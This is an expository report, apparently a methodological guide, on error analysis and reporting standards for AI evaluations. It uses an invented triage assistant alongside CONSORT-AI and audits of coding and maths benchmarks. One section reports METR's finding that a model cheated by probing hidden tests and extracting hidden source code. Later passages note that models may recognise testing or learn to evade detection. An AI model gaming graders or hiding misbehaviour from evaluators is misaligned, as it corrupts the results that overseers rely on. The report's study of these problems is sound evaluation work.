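The report should say how often the two nurses agreed before anyone settled anything. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. On a random sample of the inbox, two nurses who each called 10% of messages urgent at random would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

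κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the nurses agree on 90% of the messages, κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, so their judgements are a weak basis for deciding whether the assistant was wrong.

Two reviewers can also agree and both be wrong, so it helps to include some cases whose right answer is already known. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, did this for image benchmarks and found that the study's one human annotator had missed 4 of 14 known wrong labels. Guo also tested two AI models as judges. Together they found 68% of the wrong labels among ImageNet pictures that other models had failed, but on ImageNet-A they found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator had found there. An evaluator who relies on AI judges therefore has to measure their accuracy on the kind of item they will judge.

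### Faulty items and faulty graders

A failure can come from the model, a wrong label, a broken grader or the harness, which is the software that runs the test. If the assistant returns a blank because the harness timed out, and the live service uses the same software, patients will get blanks too. The developer should count harness failures separately and keep them in the main score unless the live system can't produce them.

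Graders have caused a lot of trouble in programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem in some code, then runs hidden tests on the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, those that OpenAI's o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any issue they flagged.

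They found that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that the description didn't. One task's tests failed every fix that lacked a function with a particular name, although the description never mentioned the name. In another 26, the tests checked features that the description didn't mention. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests checked the fixes for three. Three experts had reviewed every task in 2024 to remove this sort of fault.

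The 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. Because the best score had reached 80.9%, many of the remaining failures revealed little about the models. Some of the successes were also suspect, because passing an unfair test can be a sign of contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning reproduced a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not.

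OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before seeing the automated analysis, and judged 249 broken. When the agents had assigned a type of fault, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it 74% of the time. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

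A model can pass a broken task. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lax tests, which let incomplete fixes through, probably explain some of these passes. The engineers named lax tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%.

The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so the audit can't show how often they would have called an ordinary task broken, or how many faults the filter missed among the other 445 tasks. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have helped with both.

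### Correcting only the failures

An evaluator who finds a fault in an item the model failed will want to delete the item or give the model credit, and either correction raises the score. Some faults help the model, but an evaluator who reviews only failures will not find them.

Suppose the nurses had rejected the original label on 24 of the triage assistant's 80 errors. Counting these as correct would raise its accuracy from 92% to 94.4%, and deleting them would raise it to 94.3%. Suppose the nurses had also read a random 230 of the 920 successes and found 5 where the assistant had matched a wrong label. At that rate, about 20 of the 920 successes would be undeserved, and the corrected score would be (920 + 24 − 20) / 1,000 = 92.4%. Most of the apparent improvement would therefore have come from checking only the errors. A sample of 230 is rather small for this purpose. The 95% interval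 runs from 9 to 46 undeserved successes among the 920, which puts the corrected score between about 90% and 93.5%.

Guo measured the same effect on ImageNet-Hard, whose builders kept images that an earlier model could not classify. Selecting failures this way picks up mislabelled images, because a model that recognises the object correctly still "fails" if the label is wrong. In ImageNet's validation set, 11.1% of labels are wrong, compared with 61% among the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong.

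When Guo accepted the classes that human relabellers had found in ImageNet-Hard's ImageNet pictures, in addition to the original labels, the best model's accuracy rose by 8.0 points. When Guo accepted only the classes that were really in the picture, it rose by 1.0 point, with an interval that included zero. Under this stricter rule the model lost 13% of its original successes, which it had earned by naming things that weren't there. (The stricter calculation also left out pictures with no ImageNet class in them, so the two gains come from slightly different sets.)

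To avoid the bias, the evaluator can review every item, or a random sample of items, whether or not the model got them right. The evaluator should then fix or remove any faulty item for every model. *FrontierMath*, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how much a fuller review can find. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson's *FrontierMath* (2024) reported that experts had reviewed each problem and that second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 1 in 20. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed 135 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, a total of 42% of the original 350.

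According to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, scores rose after the audit and the ranking stayed broadly similar, which is the usual pattern. In the hardest tier, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50 problems. If the answer key was wrong for all 19, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored 62% on the old version of that tier. Such faults hardly mattered when Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, because none of the six models it tested could solve more than 2% of the problems. As models improve, though, faulty problems make up a growing share of their failures.

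Results from many models can help find suspect items. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks items for human review using only a table of which models got which items right, and a benchmark's maintainers can repeat the analysis as stronger models arrive. Choosing items this way stops a developer from reviewing only its own product's failures. It doesn't replace a random sample, though, because an item on which every model gets undeserved credit would look easy.

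### When the model cheats

Sometimes the task is sound, but the model cheats. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

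The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Counting the attempts as failures estimates what the model achieves by permitted means. It may understate what the model could do, because a model that takes the answer doesn't show whether it could have worked it out. Counting them as successes estimates how well the model can get a pass from the grader. Discarding them assumes that the model cheats on a random selection of tasks. Here it also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of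 the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That conclusion is reasonable, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it.

An evaluator should choose the main scoring rule in advance and also publish the results under the others. A developer arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous shouldn't rely on the 11.3 hours alone. It would be better to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks. METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so a rerun should keep the rest of the set-up the same.

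### Type, severity and detectability

After dealing with the faulty items, the evaluator can sort the model's own errors. For the rest of the triage example, we assume that the nurses upheld all the original labels, so the assistant's 80 errors were real. The table groups them by what seemed to go wrong. Severity, from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic), describes the worst outcome the nurses think plausible.

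| Error | Number | Severity | Would anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: symptom in indirect or unusual words | 9 | 4 | Unlikely |
| Missed: serious symptom near the end of a long message | 6 | 4 | Unlikely |
| Missed: urgent problem beside a routine request | 5 | 3 | Perhaps, when staff handle the request |
| False alarm: past illness mistaken for a current one | 28 | 1 | Yes, when a nurse opens the message |
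| False alarm: alarming word used harmlessly | 22 | 1 | Yes |
| False alarm: angry message with no medical problem | 10 | 1 | Yes |

The first three rows account for only a quarter of the errors but nearly all of the danger. A false alarm takes a nurse a minute or so to deal with, while a missed message waits in the ordinary queue, where nobody has a reason to open it early. False alarms still matter when there are many of them. Of the 140 messages the assistant flagged, 80 were urgent and 60 (43%) were not, and nurses who get used to that may start to ignore the flags.

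Liu and colleagues rank such problems using a method borrowed from engineering. The auditor scores each possible failure for its severity, how often it occurs and how likely staff are to detect it before it does harm, then combines the scores into a "risk priority number". In their example, an audit of a system that finds hip fractures in X-rays, an occurrence score of 4 meant several times a day and 1 meant at most once in six months. The auditor left out the detection score because it would have been the same for nearly all the risks, most of which staff couldn't easily detect.

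Engineers usually multiply the scores, which can rate very different failures equally. A failure that could kill someone and happens about twice a year gets 4 × 1 = 4, and so does a nuisance that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues warn that the product doesn't measure safety and should only be used to decide what to look at first. They also suggest listing outcomes so serious that they should never happen. For the triage service, reporting the number of errors at each level of severity would be more useful than one combined number.

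### Subgroups

The evaluator should next score the system on each subgroup named in the plan, including obvious ones such as age, sex and clinic. In one study that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease had a specificity of 73.3% in two of its ten external datasets and 92.2% in another. Its false-alarm rate was therefore more than three times as high in those two datasets as in the other.

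Identifying other subgroups takes knowledge of the task, and often nobody has recorded who belongs to them. A model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. A chest drain treats a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whose doctors had already found the problem, and worse on the group that included the patients who most needed it.

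Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied this and similar cases in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). Hidden stratification means that a label covers several kinds of case and the model does badly on one of them. "Lung cancer", for example, includes both solid and partly solid tumours. The researchers found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They describe three ways to look for the problem: having experts label finer categories, looking for patterns among the errors, or having an algorithm group similar cases.

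The hip-fracture audit used the second method. The auditor noticed that patients with abnormal bones or joints kept appearing among the errors, then labelled every such hip in the data. The system was wrong on 50% of them, compared with 2.5% overall. The auditor needed the extra labels to calculate the 50% rate, because a list of errors doesn't include the cases the system got right.

In the triage example, a nurse reading the errors notices that many of the writers seem to speak English as a second language. The inbox doesn't record this, so another nurse labels all 1,000 messages for it without seeing the assistant's answers.

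| | Second-language messages | Other messages | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Urgent messages missed | 8 of 10 | 12 of 90 | 20 of 100 |
| False alarms | 7 of 40 | 53 of 860 | 60 of 900 |
| Total errors | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 93% | 92% |
| Accuracy of marking nothing urgent | 80% | 91% | 90% |

The assistant is less accurate on second-language messages than a program that marks nothing urgent, and it misses most of the urgent ones. The group is small, so the 95% intervals are wide, from about 56% to 81% for accuracy and from 49% to 94% for the share of urgent messages missed.

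A small group has little effect on the total, but it may be much larger in use. The evaluator can estimate the effect by reweighting, which means multiplying each group's accuracy by its expected share of the traffic and adding up the results. If second-language messages were 40% of the inbox instead of 5%, overall accuracy would be

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 93.2% ≈ 84%

or between about 78% and 88%, given the uncertainty about the smaller group. The effect on urgent messages is far worse. If each group keeps its error rates and its share of urgent messages, the assistant would miss about 52% of all urgent messages, up from 20%. With only 10 urgent second-language messages to go on, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a third to 60%.

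### Confirming a subgroup that nobody planned

Checking enough groups will turn up one with a high error rate by chance. Even if the assistant were 92% accurate for every group, there would be about a 59% chance that at least one of 20 separate groups of 50 messages had 8 or more errors. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads to confirm in a large enough sample.

The second-language result is unlikely to be due to chance. At 92% accuracy, 15 or more errors in 50 messages would happen about 5 times in a million, so even a search of hundreds of groups would be unlikely to produce it. This assumes the messages are independent. If most of the 15 errors came from two or three patients, the result might reflect something about those patients rather than second-language writers in general.

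The developer should still collect new second-language messages and score them separately. With 200 new messages, the interval for accuracy would shrink to about ±6 points, and about 40 of the messages would be urgent. The report should use the new figure, because the nurse noticed this group partly for its very bad result, and results noticed for that reason tend to be less extreme when measured again.

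Algorithms can search for groups that nobody has thought of, often by looking for clusters with many errors in the model's internal representations of the cases. But *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to disregard differences that are irrelevant to the task, such as how staff took an image, so cases that share such a difference may not cluster together. Sorting by recorded attributes can also miss failures, because *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that those that matter clinically don't always correspond to the information developers have, so reading the errors is still necessary with either method.

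### Testing a suspected cause

Reading the errors suggests causes but can't establish them. Second-language writers might use unusual phrases, write shorter messages or have different illnesses, and each explanation calls for a different remedy. To test the first, the developer could have someone rewrite the second-language messages in fluent English, with the same medical content and length, then run the assistant on the new versions.

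There should be two controls. The first is to rerun the original messages unchanged. If the assistant's answers vary from run to run, some errors will disappear by chance, especially as the developer chose messages that the assistant had got wrong. The second is to rewrite messages that the assistant got right, since the editing may cause new errors. If rewriting fixes 11 of the 15 errors, rerunning fixes one and the edits cause almost no new errors, the original wording very probably caused most of the 15.

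The developer could then train the assistant on more messages of this kind, or lower the threshold at which it marks a message urgent and accept more false alarms. If neither works, the service could send second-language messages straight to a nurse, provided it can identify them before they reach the assistant. Liu and colleagues caution that excluding a group from a system may leave that group with worse care, so the service would need to check how long those patients wait.

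Once the developer has used the 80 errors to improve the assistant, the 1,000 messages are no longer an independent test of it, so the new version needs a new test set.

### What the errors can't reveal

Analysing the errors from a test cannot uncover mistakes on kinds of cases that the test left out. If no parents wrote to the inbox, for example, reading the errors will not uncover mistakes about infants. A type of error that occurs once in 10,000 messages will probably not appear in a test of 1,000 either.

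Errors that the adjudicators share are just as hard to find. If a patient describes a heart attack as indigestion, both adjudicators may make the same mistake as the original nurse and the assistant, and the review would then wrongly confirm the assistant's answer as correct.

When models can cheat, the review also depends on detecting it. METR's three estimates all concern detected cheating, so any cheating it missed still counts as honest success. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour fairly overt, which somewhat reassured it. It says it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

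## What clinical reporting standards require, and how far they transfer

An error analysis helps outsiders only if they can read what the evaluators did and found. Medicine has long had the same problem with incomplete reports of clinical trials. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so the groups should differ only in the treatment, apart from chance differences. If a report omits that a fifth of the treated patients dropped out, readers can't tell whether the treatment helped or the sickest patients left.

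Medical researchers and journals therefore adopted reporting standards, agreed lists of what a study report must state so that readers can judge it. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which dates from 1996. It requires authors to state, among other things, how they chose the number of participants, who knew which treatment each participant got, how many participants left and why, and what harms occurred.

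### How experts agreed on CONSORT-AI

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, added 14 items, known as CONSORT-AI, for trials of AI systems. They first searched the US trial registry in May 2019 and found 316 trials of AI, only seven of which had published results. They drew up 29 candidate items from these trials, an earlier review of medical imaging studies and expert advice.

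They then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. The first round had 103 participants, and 91 of them continued to the second. Participants scored each item for importance from 1 to 9 and suggested 12 more. In January 2020, 31 people met for two days to discuss and vote on all 41 items. An item needed 80% of the votes to pass. The one on poor-quality input data got 77%, then passed with 97% after the group reworded it. Finally, 34 people checked that the wording was clear.

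This process shows which items informed people consider important, but not that reporting them leads to better decisions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had few finished trials to learn from.

### The fourteen items

The table applies the items to a trial of the invented triage assistant. The last column gives the share of 65 later trials that met each item, as reported in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2024).

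| What authors must state | In a trial of the invented assistant | Trials that met it |
|---|---|---|
| That the treatment involves AI, and the type of model (title or abstract) | A language model | 89% |
| Intended use (title or abstract) | Marking patients' messages as urgent or not | 100% |
| Purpose, users and place in patients' care | Nurses see the label before they open a message | 98% |
| Which participants were eligible | Adults registered at three clinics | 98% |
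| Which input data were eligible | Messages in English without photographs | 74% |
| How the system fitted into the trial setting | It ran inside the clinics' inbox software | 98% |
| Version | 2.1 | 20% |
| How researchers acquired and selected the input data | Every eligible message from 1 March | 97% |
| What happened to poor or missing input data | Blank messages went to a nurse | 63% |
| People's part in handling the input, and the skill they needed | Staff could forward messages, with no special training | 97% |
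| Output | "Urgent" or "not urgent" | 100% |
| How the output affected decisions | Nurses answered messages marked urgent first | 100% |
| Results of any error analysis, or the reason for having none | Two nurses reviewed a random sample of messages | 77% |
| Whether and how others can get the system or its code | The developer sells licences but keeps the code private | 42% |

The item on performance errors, listed under harms, requires authors to report the results of any analysis of these errors and how they identified them. If no such analysis was planned or done, the checklist requires authors to "justify why not". The accompanying explanation says "explain why not", which is a weaker demand because authors can explain an omission without showing that it was justified.

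Even the stricter wording doesn't require researchers to analyse errors. They can comply by writing one sentence about why they didn't. They also decide what counts as a performance error, which can be anything from a small fall in accuracy to a failure to produce any output. Liu and colleagues encourage researchers to compare error rates across subgroups, but the item doesn't require it. They included the item because AI systems can make errors that people find hard to foresee, and because a widely used system could cause harm on a very large scale. These are good reasons to require the analysis itself, which a customer commissioning an assurance report can do.

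The group also discussed systems that keep learning while in use, but left them out because health care had no concrete examples at the time. For ordinary updates, authors should say whether the version changed during the trial and, if so, what changed and why.

### Standards for other kinds of study

CONSORT-AI covers reports of finished trials, and its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers protocols, the plans researchers write before a trial starts. According to The Publication Plan's *New artificial intelligence specific extension to the SPIRIT guidelines published* (2021), a protocol should include the existing evidence that validates the system and plans to identify and analyse performance errors. A reader with both the protocol and the trial report can check whether the researchers did the analysis they had promised.

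Other standards cover earlier stages of evaluation. Martindale and colleagues point to STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, which compare a system's answers with the correct diagnosis, and to TRIPOD+AI for studies that develop or validate a model. TRIPOD-LLM does a similar job for language models, and DECIDE-AI covers a system's early use in clinics. The invented assistant's test on 1,000 old messages most resembles a study of diagnostic accuracy. A trial would come later and could test, for example, whether urgent patients get replies sooner when nurses can see the labels. CONSORT's items on random assignment therefore have no equivalent in a benchmark report, although the items on versions, inputs and errors do.

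Hopewell, Chan and colleagues revised the main CONSORT checklist in April 2025. Their *CONSORT 2025 statement* has 30 items and a new section on open science, and draws on a survey of 317 people. A summary by ECRIN, a European clinical research network, also titled *CONSORT 2025 statement*, lists new items on assessing harms and handling missing data. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* also places more emphasis on harms in protocols.

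The revision also removed the separate item on generalisability and moved it into the item on a trial's limitations. CONSORT-AI's developers had added nothing on generalisation because they judged the existing CONSORT items sufficient, and they don't seem to have updated CONSORT-AI since. An author who follows both lists can now cover generalisation in a sentence or two about limitations, which would be too little for an assurance report, where generalisation is usually the main claim.

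### Whether authors follow the standards

Martindale and colleagues reviewed 65 reports of AI trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI came out. The median trial met 90% of the items in CONSORT and CONSORT-AI combined, even though 10 reports mentioned using CONSORT-AI and 41 mentioned no standard.

Despite that median, important details were often missing. Only about 13 trials stated which version of the system they had tested, so a hospital buying the product today usually can't tell whether the evidence applies to the version it would get. Only 31% said how to obtain the full protocol, which makes it hard to check whether the researchers changed their plans.

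Martindale and colleagues counted a trial as meeting the error item if it analysed errors, if it gave a reason for having no analysis, or if the item didn't apply, so the 77% is not the share of trials that analysed errors. They write that relatively few trials reported the item and that exploring AI failures is still not standard practice. They had particular difficulty with systems that deliver therapy or counselling, because it was unclear what an error would look like beyond obvious nonsense. Evaluators of general-purpose chatbots have the same difficulty.

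It is also unclear how much the standards themselves improve reports. Trials that cited CONSORT-AI met a median of 96% of items, compared with 84% for those that cited no standard, but careful authors are probably more likely to cite one. Newer trials did no better than older ones. Journals' rules may help, since trials in journals that required the 2010 version of CONSORT met a median of 92% of items, compared with 82% in other journals. Only two of the 52 journals required CONSORT-AI, and the two trials they published met every item. A developer that publishes its own assurance report usually has no editor to enforce a reporting standard.

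(Liu and other developers of CONSORT-AI took part in this review. They knew what each item meant, but they were also assessing the uptake of their own standard.)

*Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) sets out a plan for a more thorough review of AI trials. The review would record how often errors and harms occurred, how serious they were and how researchers analysed them, including by subgroup. Data collection began in April 2024. Preliminary searches had already shown that trial reports often did not mention adverse events, meaning bad outcomes during or after treatment, whatever the cause.

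### Complete reports of weak studies

Kale and colleagues also planned to rate each trial's risk of bias, which Martindale and colleagues had not done. This is a separate check from whether the report is complete, since a poor trial can still be reported completely.

Suppose 20% of urgent messages to the invented service currently wait more than a day for a reply, and the assistant would cut this to 10%. A trial with 50 urgent messages in each group would have only about a 29% chance of detecting the improvement at the 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 196 in each group, assuming the messages are independent. The smaller trial could still meet every CONSORT item, because the researchers only have to say how they chose the sample size. Complete reporting would let readers see that the trial was too small.

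### What evaluators can borrow

Some AI evaluations are randomised trials. In a human uplift study, researchers give some people access to an AI system and compare their performance with that of people without it. Developers use such studies to test, for example, whether a model would help a novice with dangerous laboratory work.

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running such studies. One complained that developers' published summaries often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complicated. CONSORT would have required these details.

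*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for these studies, drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They cover design and analysis as well as reporting. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. It excludes studies based purely on benchmarks, but much of its advice would suit a benchmark report too.

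It recommends defining the population a study represents and then reporting how closely the sample matches it. It also recommends registering the plan in advance and reporting every departure from it. A well-scoped conclusion, on its account, names the population, the AI system, the comparison, the outcome, the size of the effect and the period. For the invented assistant, such a conclusion might read:

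> In a six-month trial at three clinics, 10% of urgent messages from adults writing in English waited more than a day in the weeks when nurses could see version 2.1's labels, compared with 20% in the weeks when they could not (95% interval for the difference, 2 to 18 points). We have no evidence about other clinics, later versions or messages about children.

CONSORT's participant diagram, which shows how many people entered a trial, left it and reached the final analysis, also transfers well. Suppose the triage developer had collected 1,100 messages for its benchmark, dropped 60 because the nurses disagreed about them and 40 because the software timed out, and then reported 920 correct out of 1,000. If the 40 timeouts count as failures, accuracy falls from 92% to about 88% (920 out of 1,040). A reader can make that correction only if the report accounts for all 1,100 messages.

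*Principles and Guidelines* recommends deciding beforehand which harms to look for, such as over-reliance or loss of skill, measuring them the same way in both groups, and reporting all of them, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. In the triage trial, researchers might record how often nurses leave messages marked "not urgent" unread until the next day.

A benchmark report needs to include the origin of the training data. None of the 14 CONSORT-AI items covers this, although *Principles and Guidelines* describes CONSORT-AI as doing so. The omission matters little in a trial whose patients arrive after training has finished, but in a benchmark report it would hide possible contamination.

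### How strong the evidence must be

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for novel claims about an AI system's effect, instead of the 0.05 used in most medical research. It sets this stricter threshold because false positives could set bad precedents in a young field.

In the triage trial with 196 urgent messages in each group, this would reduce the chance of detecting the improvement from 80% to about 50%. Restoring it to 80% would take about 333 messages in each group. That may be reasonable for a claim that a product helps patients. It seems the wrong default for a study of whether a model helps people build weapons, where missing a real effect is the more dangerous mistake. The paper's advice to report effect sizes with confidence intervals is more useful there, because the top of the interval shows how much help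 the study can't rule out.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects formal hypothesis testing for uplift studies, a view its researchers reached after trying out their protocol on volunteers. They prefer a detailed description of how the AI system changes what people do, and argue that regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from such studies.

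A description like that can show how a model helps, which a p-value can't. For this reason, *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends recording participants' screens and interviewing them. But a developer that cites an uplift study as grounds for releasing a model also needs an estimate of the effect and its uncertainty, because release is a yes-or-no decision.

### Changing models and changing users

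A drug's formula normally stays the same during a trial, but a company can change an AI model at any time. One of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed a model refusing more requests than before, and could no longer get the earlier version. A change like this can bias the comparison if it affects one trial group more than the other. The comparison may still be valid if the change affects everyone equally, but the result describes a system that changed during the trial.

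Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study. This requires the developer's cooperation, and the developer will still release a new version afterwards. Repeating a trial takes much more work than rerunning a benchmark because it means recruiting new participants. The triage service could first run its old test messages through version 2.2. If nearly all of them get the same labels as they did from version 2.1, including the urgent ones, the trial's result probably still applies. If not, the service needs new evidence.

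People's skill with AI changes too. An interviewee from an AI company expected complete novices to gain little from a model at first and perhaps more after six months of practice. A finding that a model gives no dangerous help can therefore go out of date even if the model stays the same. Researchers can train participants first or analyse experienced users separately, which at least shows whether skill makes a difference.

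### Keeping the two groups apart

Patients in a drug trial's comparison group usually can't get the drug, but people in an uplift study's comparison group can often open another chatbot. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops and offering an amnesty afterwards to participants who admit to cheating.

Researchers can also estimate how much the mixing diluted the effect. Suppose 80% of the people with permission to use the model did so, while 20% of the comparison group used something equivalent. If the first group succeeded 6 percentage points more often, the effect on people who used AI only because of their assignment was about

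6 / (0.80 − 0.20) = 10 percentage points

This assumes that permission to use AI affected success only by leading people to use it, and that it discouraged nobody from using it. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends the 6-point figure as the main result and the undiluted 10-point estimate as a check. For a dangerous capability, a safety assessor should give the 10-point estimate at least as much attention, because determined attackers will use the model.

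The groups can also affect each other. If the invented service showed nurses the labels for a random half of its messages, they would answer urgent messages in that half sooner and other messages later, so the trial would exaggerate the benefit. Showing labels for all messages in some weeks and for none in others would largely avoid this, but messages within a week are not independent, so the trial would need more messages.

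### Open-ended uses and missing populations

A general-purpose model has far more uses than any trial can cover. Another interviewee warned Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on others. Medicine deals with this by limiting the claim, since a successful trial of a drug for one disease doesn't show that it works for another. CONSORT-AI's items on intended use are also meant to limit the claim.

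That works for the triage assistant, which has one use. It works less well for a claim that a general model is safe to release, because people who want to misuse the model won't keep to the developer's list of uses. Some interviewees proposed shared libraries of test tasks. These would widen coverage, but only to routes to misuse that somebody has already thought of.

A clinic can list its patients, while nobody can list all the questions that people might ask a model. This gives medicine less of an advantage than it may seem to, because trials rarely draw their patients at random from everyone with a disease. Random assignment makes the comparison within a trial fair, but researchers rely on clear eligibility criteria, several sites and judgement to extend the result to other patients. Of the 65 trials that Martindale and colleagues reviewed, 39 took place at a single site. Evaluators of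 AI can also define eligible cases and test at several sites, and a service with a real inbox can even sample from it at random.

Cases are harder when the people of interest won't take part. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, so they use students or professionals, whose skills and motives are different. They can justify their choice of participants and describe these differences, but a larger trial wouldn't remove them.

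### Systems that react to being tested

People may behave differently if they know which treatment they are getting, so medical researchers often hide it from them. Participants in an uplift study can see whether they have an AI system, but the researchers can still hide this from whoever grades the results.

Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, which a drug cannot do. For claims that a model behaves well, this is probably the most serious weakness in the medical analogy. No CONSORT-AI item addresses it, and it isn't among the nine challenges that Paskov and colleagues identified.

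Checking a model on real traffic is a partial answer, but evaluators can't do this for the most dangerous behaviour because they can't let a model attack a real target as a test.

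## What AI evaluation standards require and what developers report

Some newer AI guidance covers systems that detect when they are being tested, which medical reporting standards don't. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that evaluators report any case where a model's output includes a statement that it is being tested, and discuss how this might affect the result. The Network's ten members include the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union.

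### Five documents and their status

None of the five main documents is itself a law.

- STREAM is a proposal. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for how developers report benchmarks of chemical and biological capability, which test whether a model might help someone make a weapon.
- The Network's document is guidance for outside evaluators who run automated tests.
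- NIST AI 800-2 is draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The Network's guidance, published in July, still cites the draft.
- The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter concerns model evaluations.
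- VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist, which *Frontier Lag* published as a candidate for public comment.

The table omits the Network's guidance because it builds partly on NIST's draft, and VERSIO-AI because it mainly concerns model versions and settings. It compares the other three documents.

| | STREAM (proposal) | Network (guidance) | EU code, Appendix 3 (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim scope | Required: the threat each test concerns, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion | Define what the test measures and leaves out; interpreting results is out of scope | Implied by external validity |
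| Contamination | Absent | Consider the risk when choosing a benchmark | Implied by internal validity |
| Uncertainty | Required: an interval or similar measure | Report an interval or standard error; use power analysis where possible | Implied by internal validity and reproducibility |
| External validity | Note major differences from real-world capability | Match the conditions of use as far as practical | Required |
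| Error analysis | Absent | Read transcripts, especially of failures, and categorise what went wrong | Implied at most, by internal validity |

The entries for the EU code are based on the Network's summary, which lists the code's three requirements as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means roughly that a result is not an artefact of how the evaluators ran the test. Leaked test items and faulty graders would both undermine it, so an evaluator would have to check for both to demonstrate it.

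### What a compliant report can leave out

STREAM has the most detailed reporting requirements. A report gets one point, half a point or nothing on each of 28 criteria, and McCaslin and colleagues consider it sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all of them. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and had five people score two real reports using a near-final version of STREAM to find unclear wording.

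The criteria cover much of what an outsider would need. A report must state how many items the model answered, who wrote the answer key, which safeguards were active and how the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance. If people graded the answers, it must state how well the graders agreed. If it compares the model with human experts, it must state the experts' qualifications, how long they had and how the evaluators motivated them.

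No criterion requires a check for contamination or an analysis of the model's errors. The nearest thing to a contamination check is a sample answer in which a developer mentions that it didn't train its automated *grader* on the test questions. Another sample answer describes evaluators who looked through transcripts for spurious failures.

If the invented triage developer adapted STREAM to its own report, it would state the number of messages, the nurses' qualifications, how closely they agreed, the assistant's version and a confidence interval. The report could meet every criterion without disclosing whether the underlying model had been trained on the messages, or that the assistant missed 8 of the 10 urgent messages from people writing in a second language.

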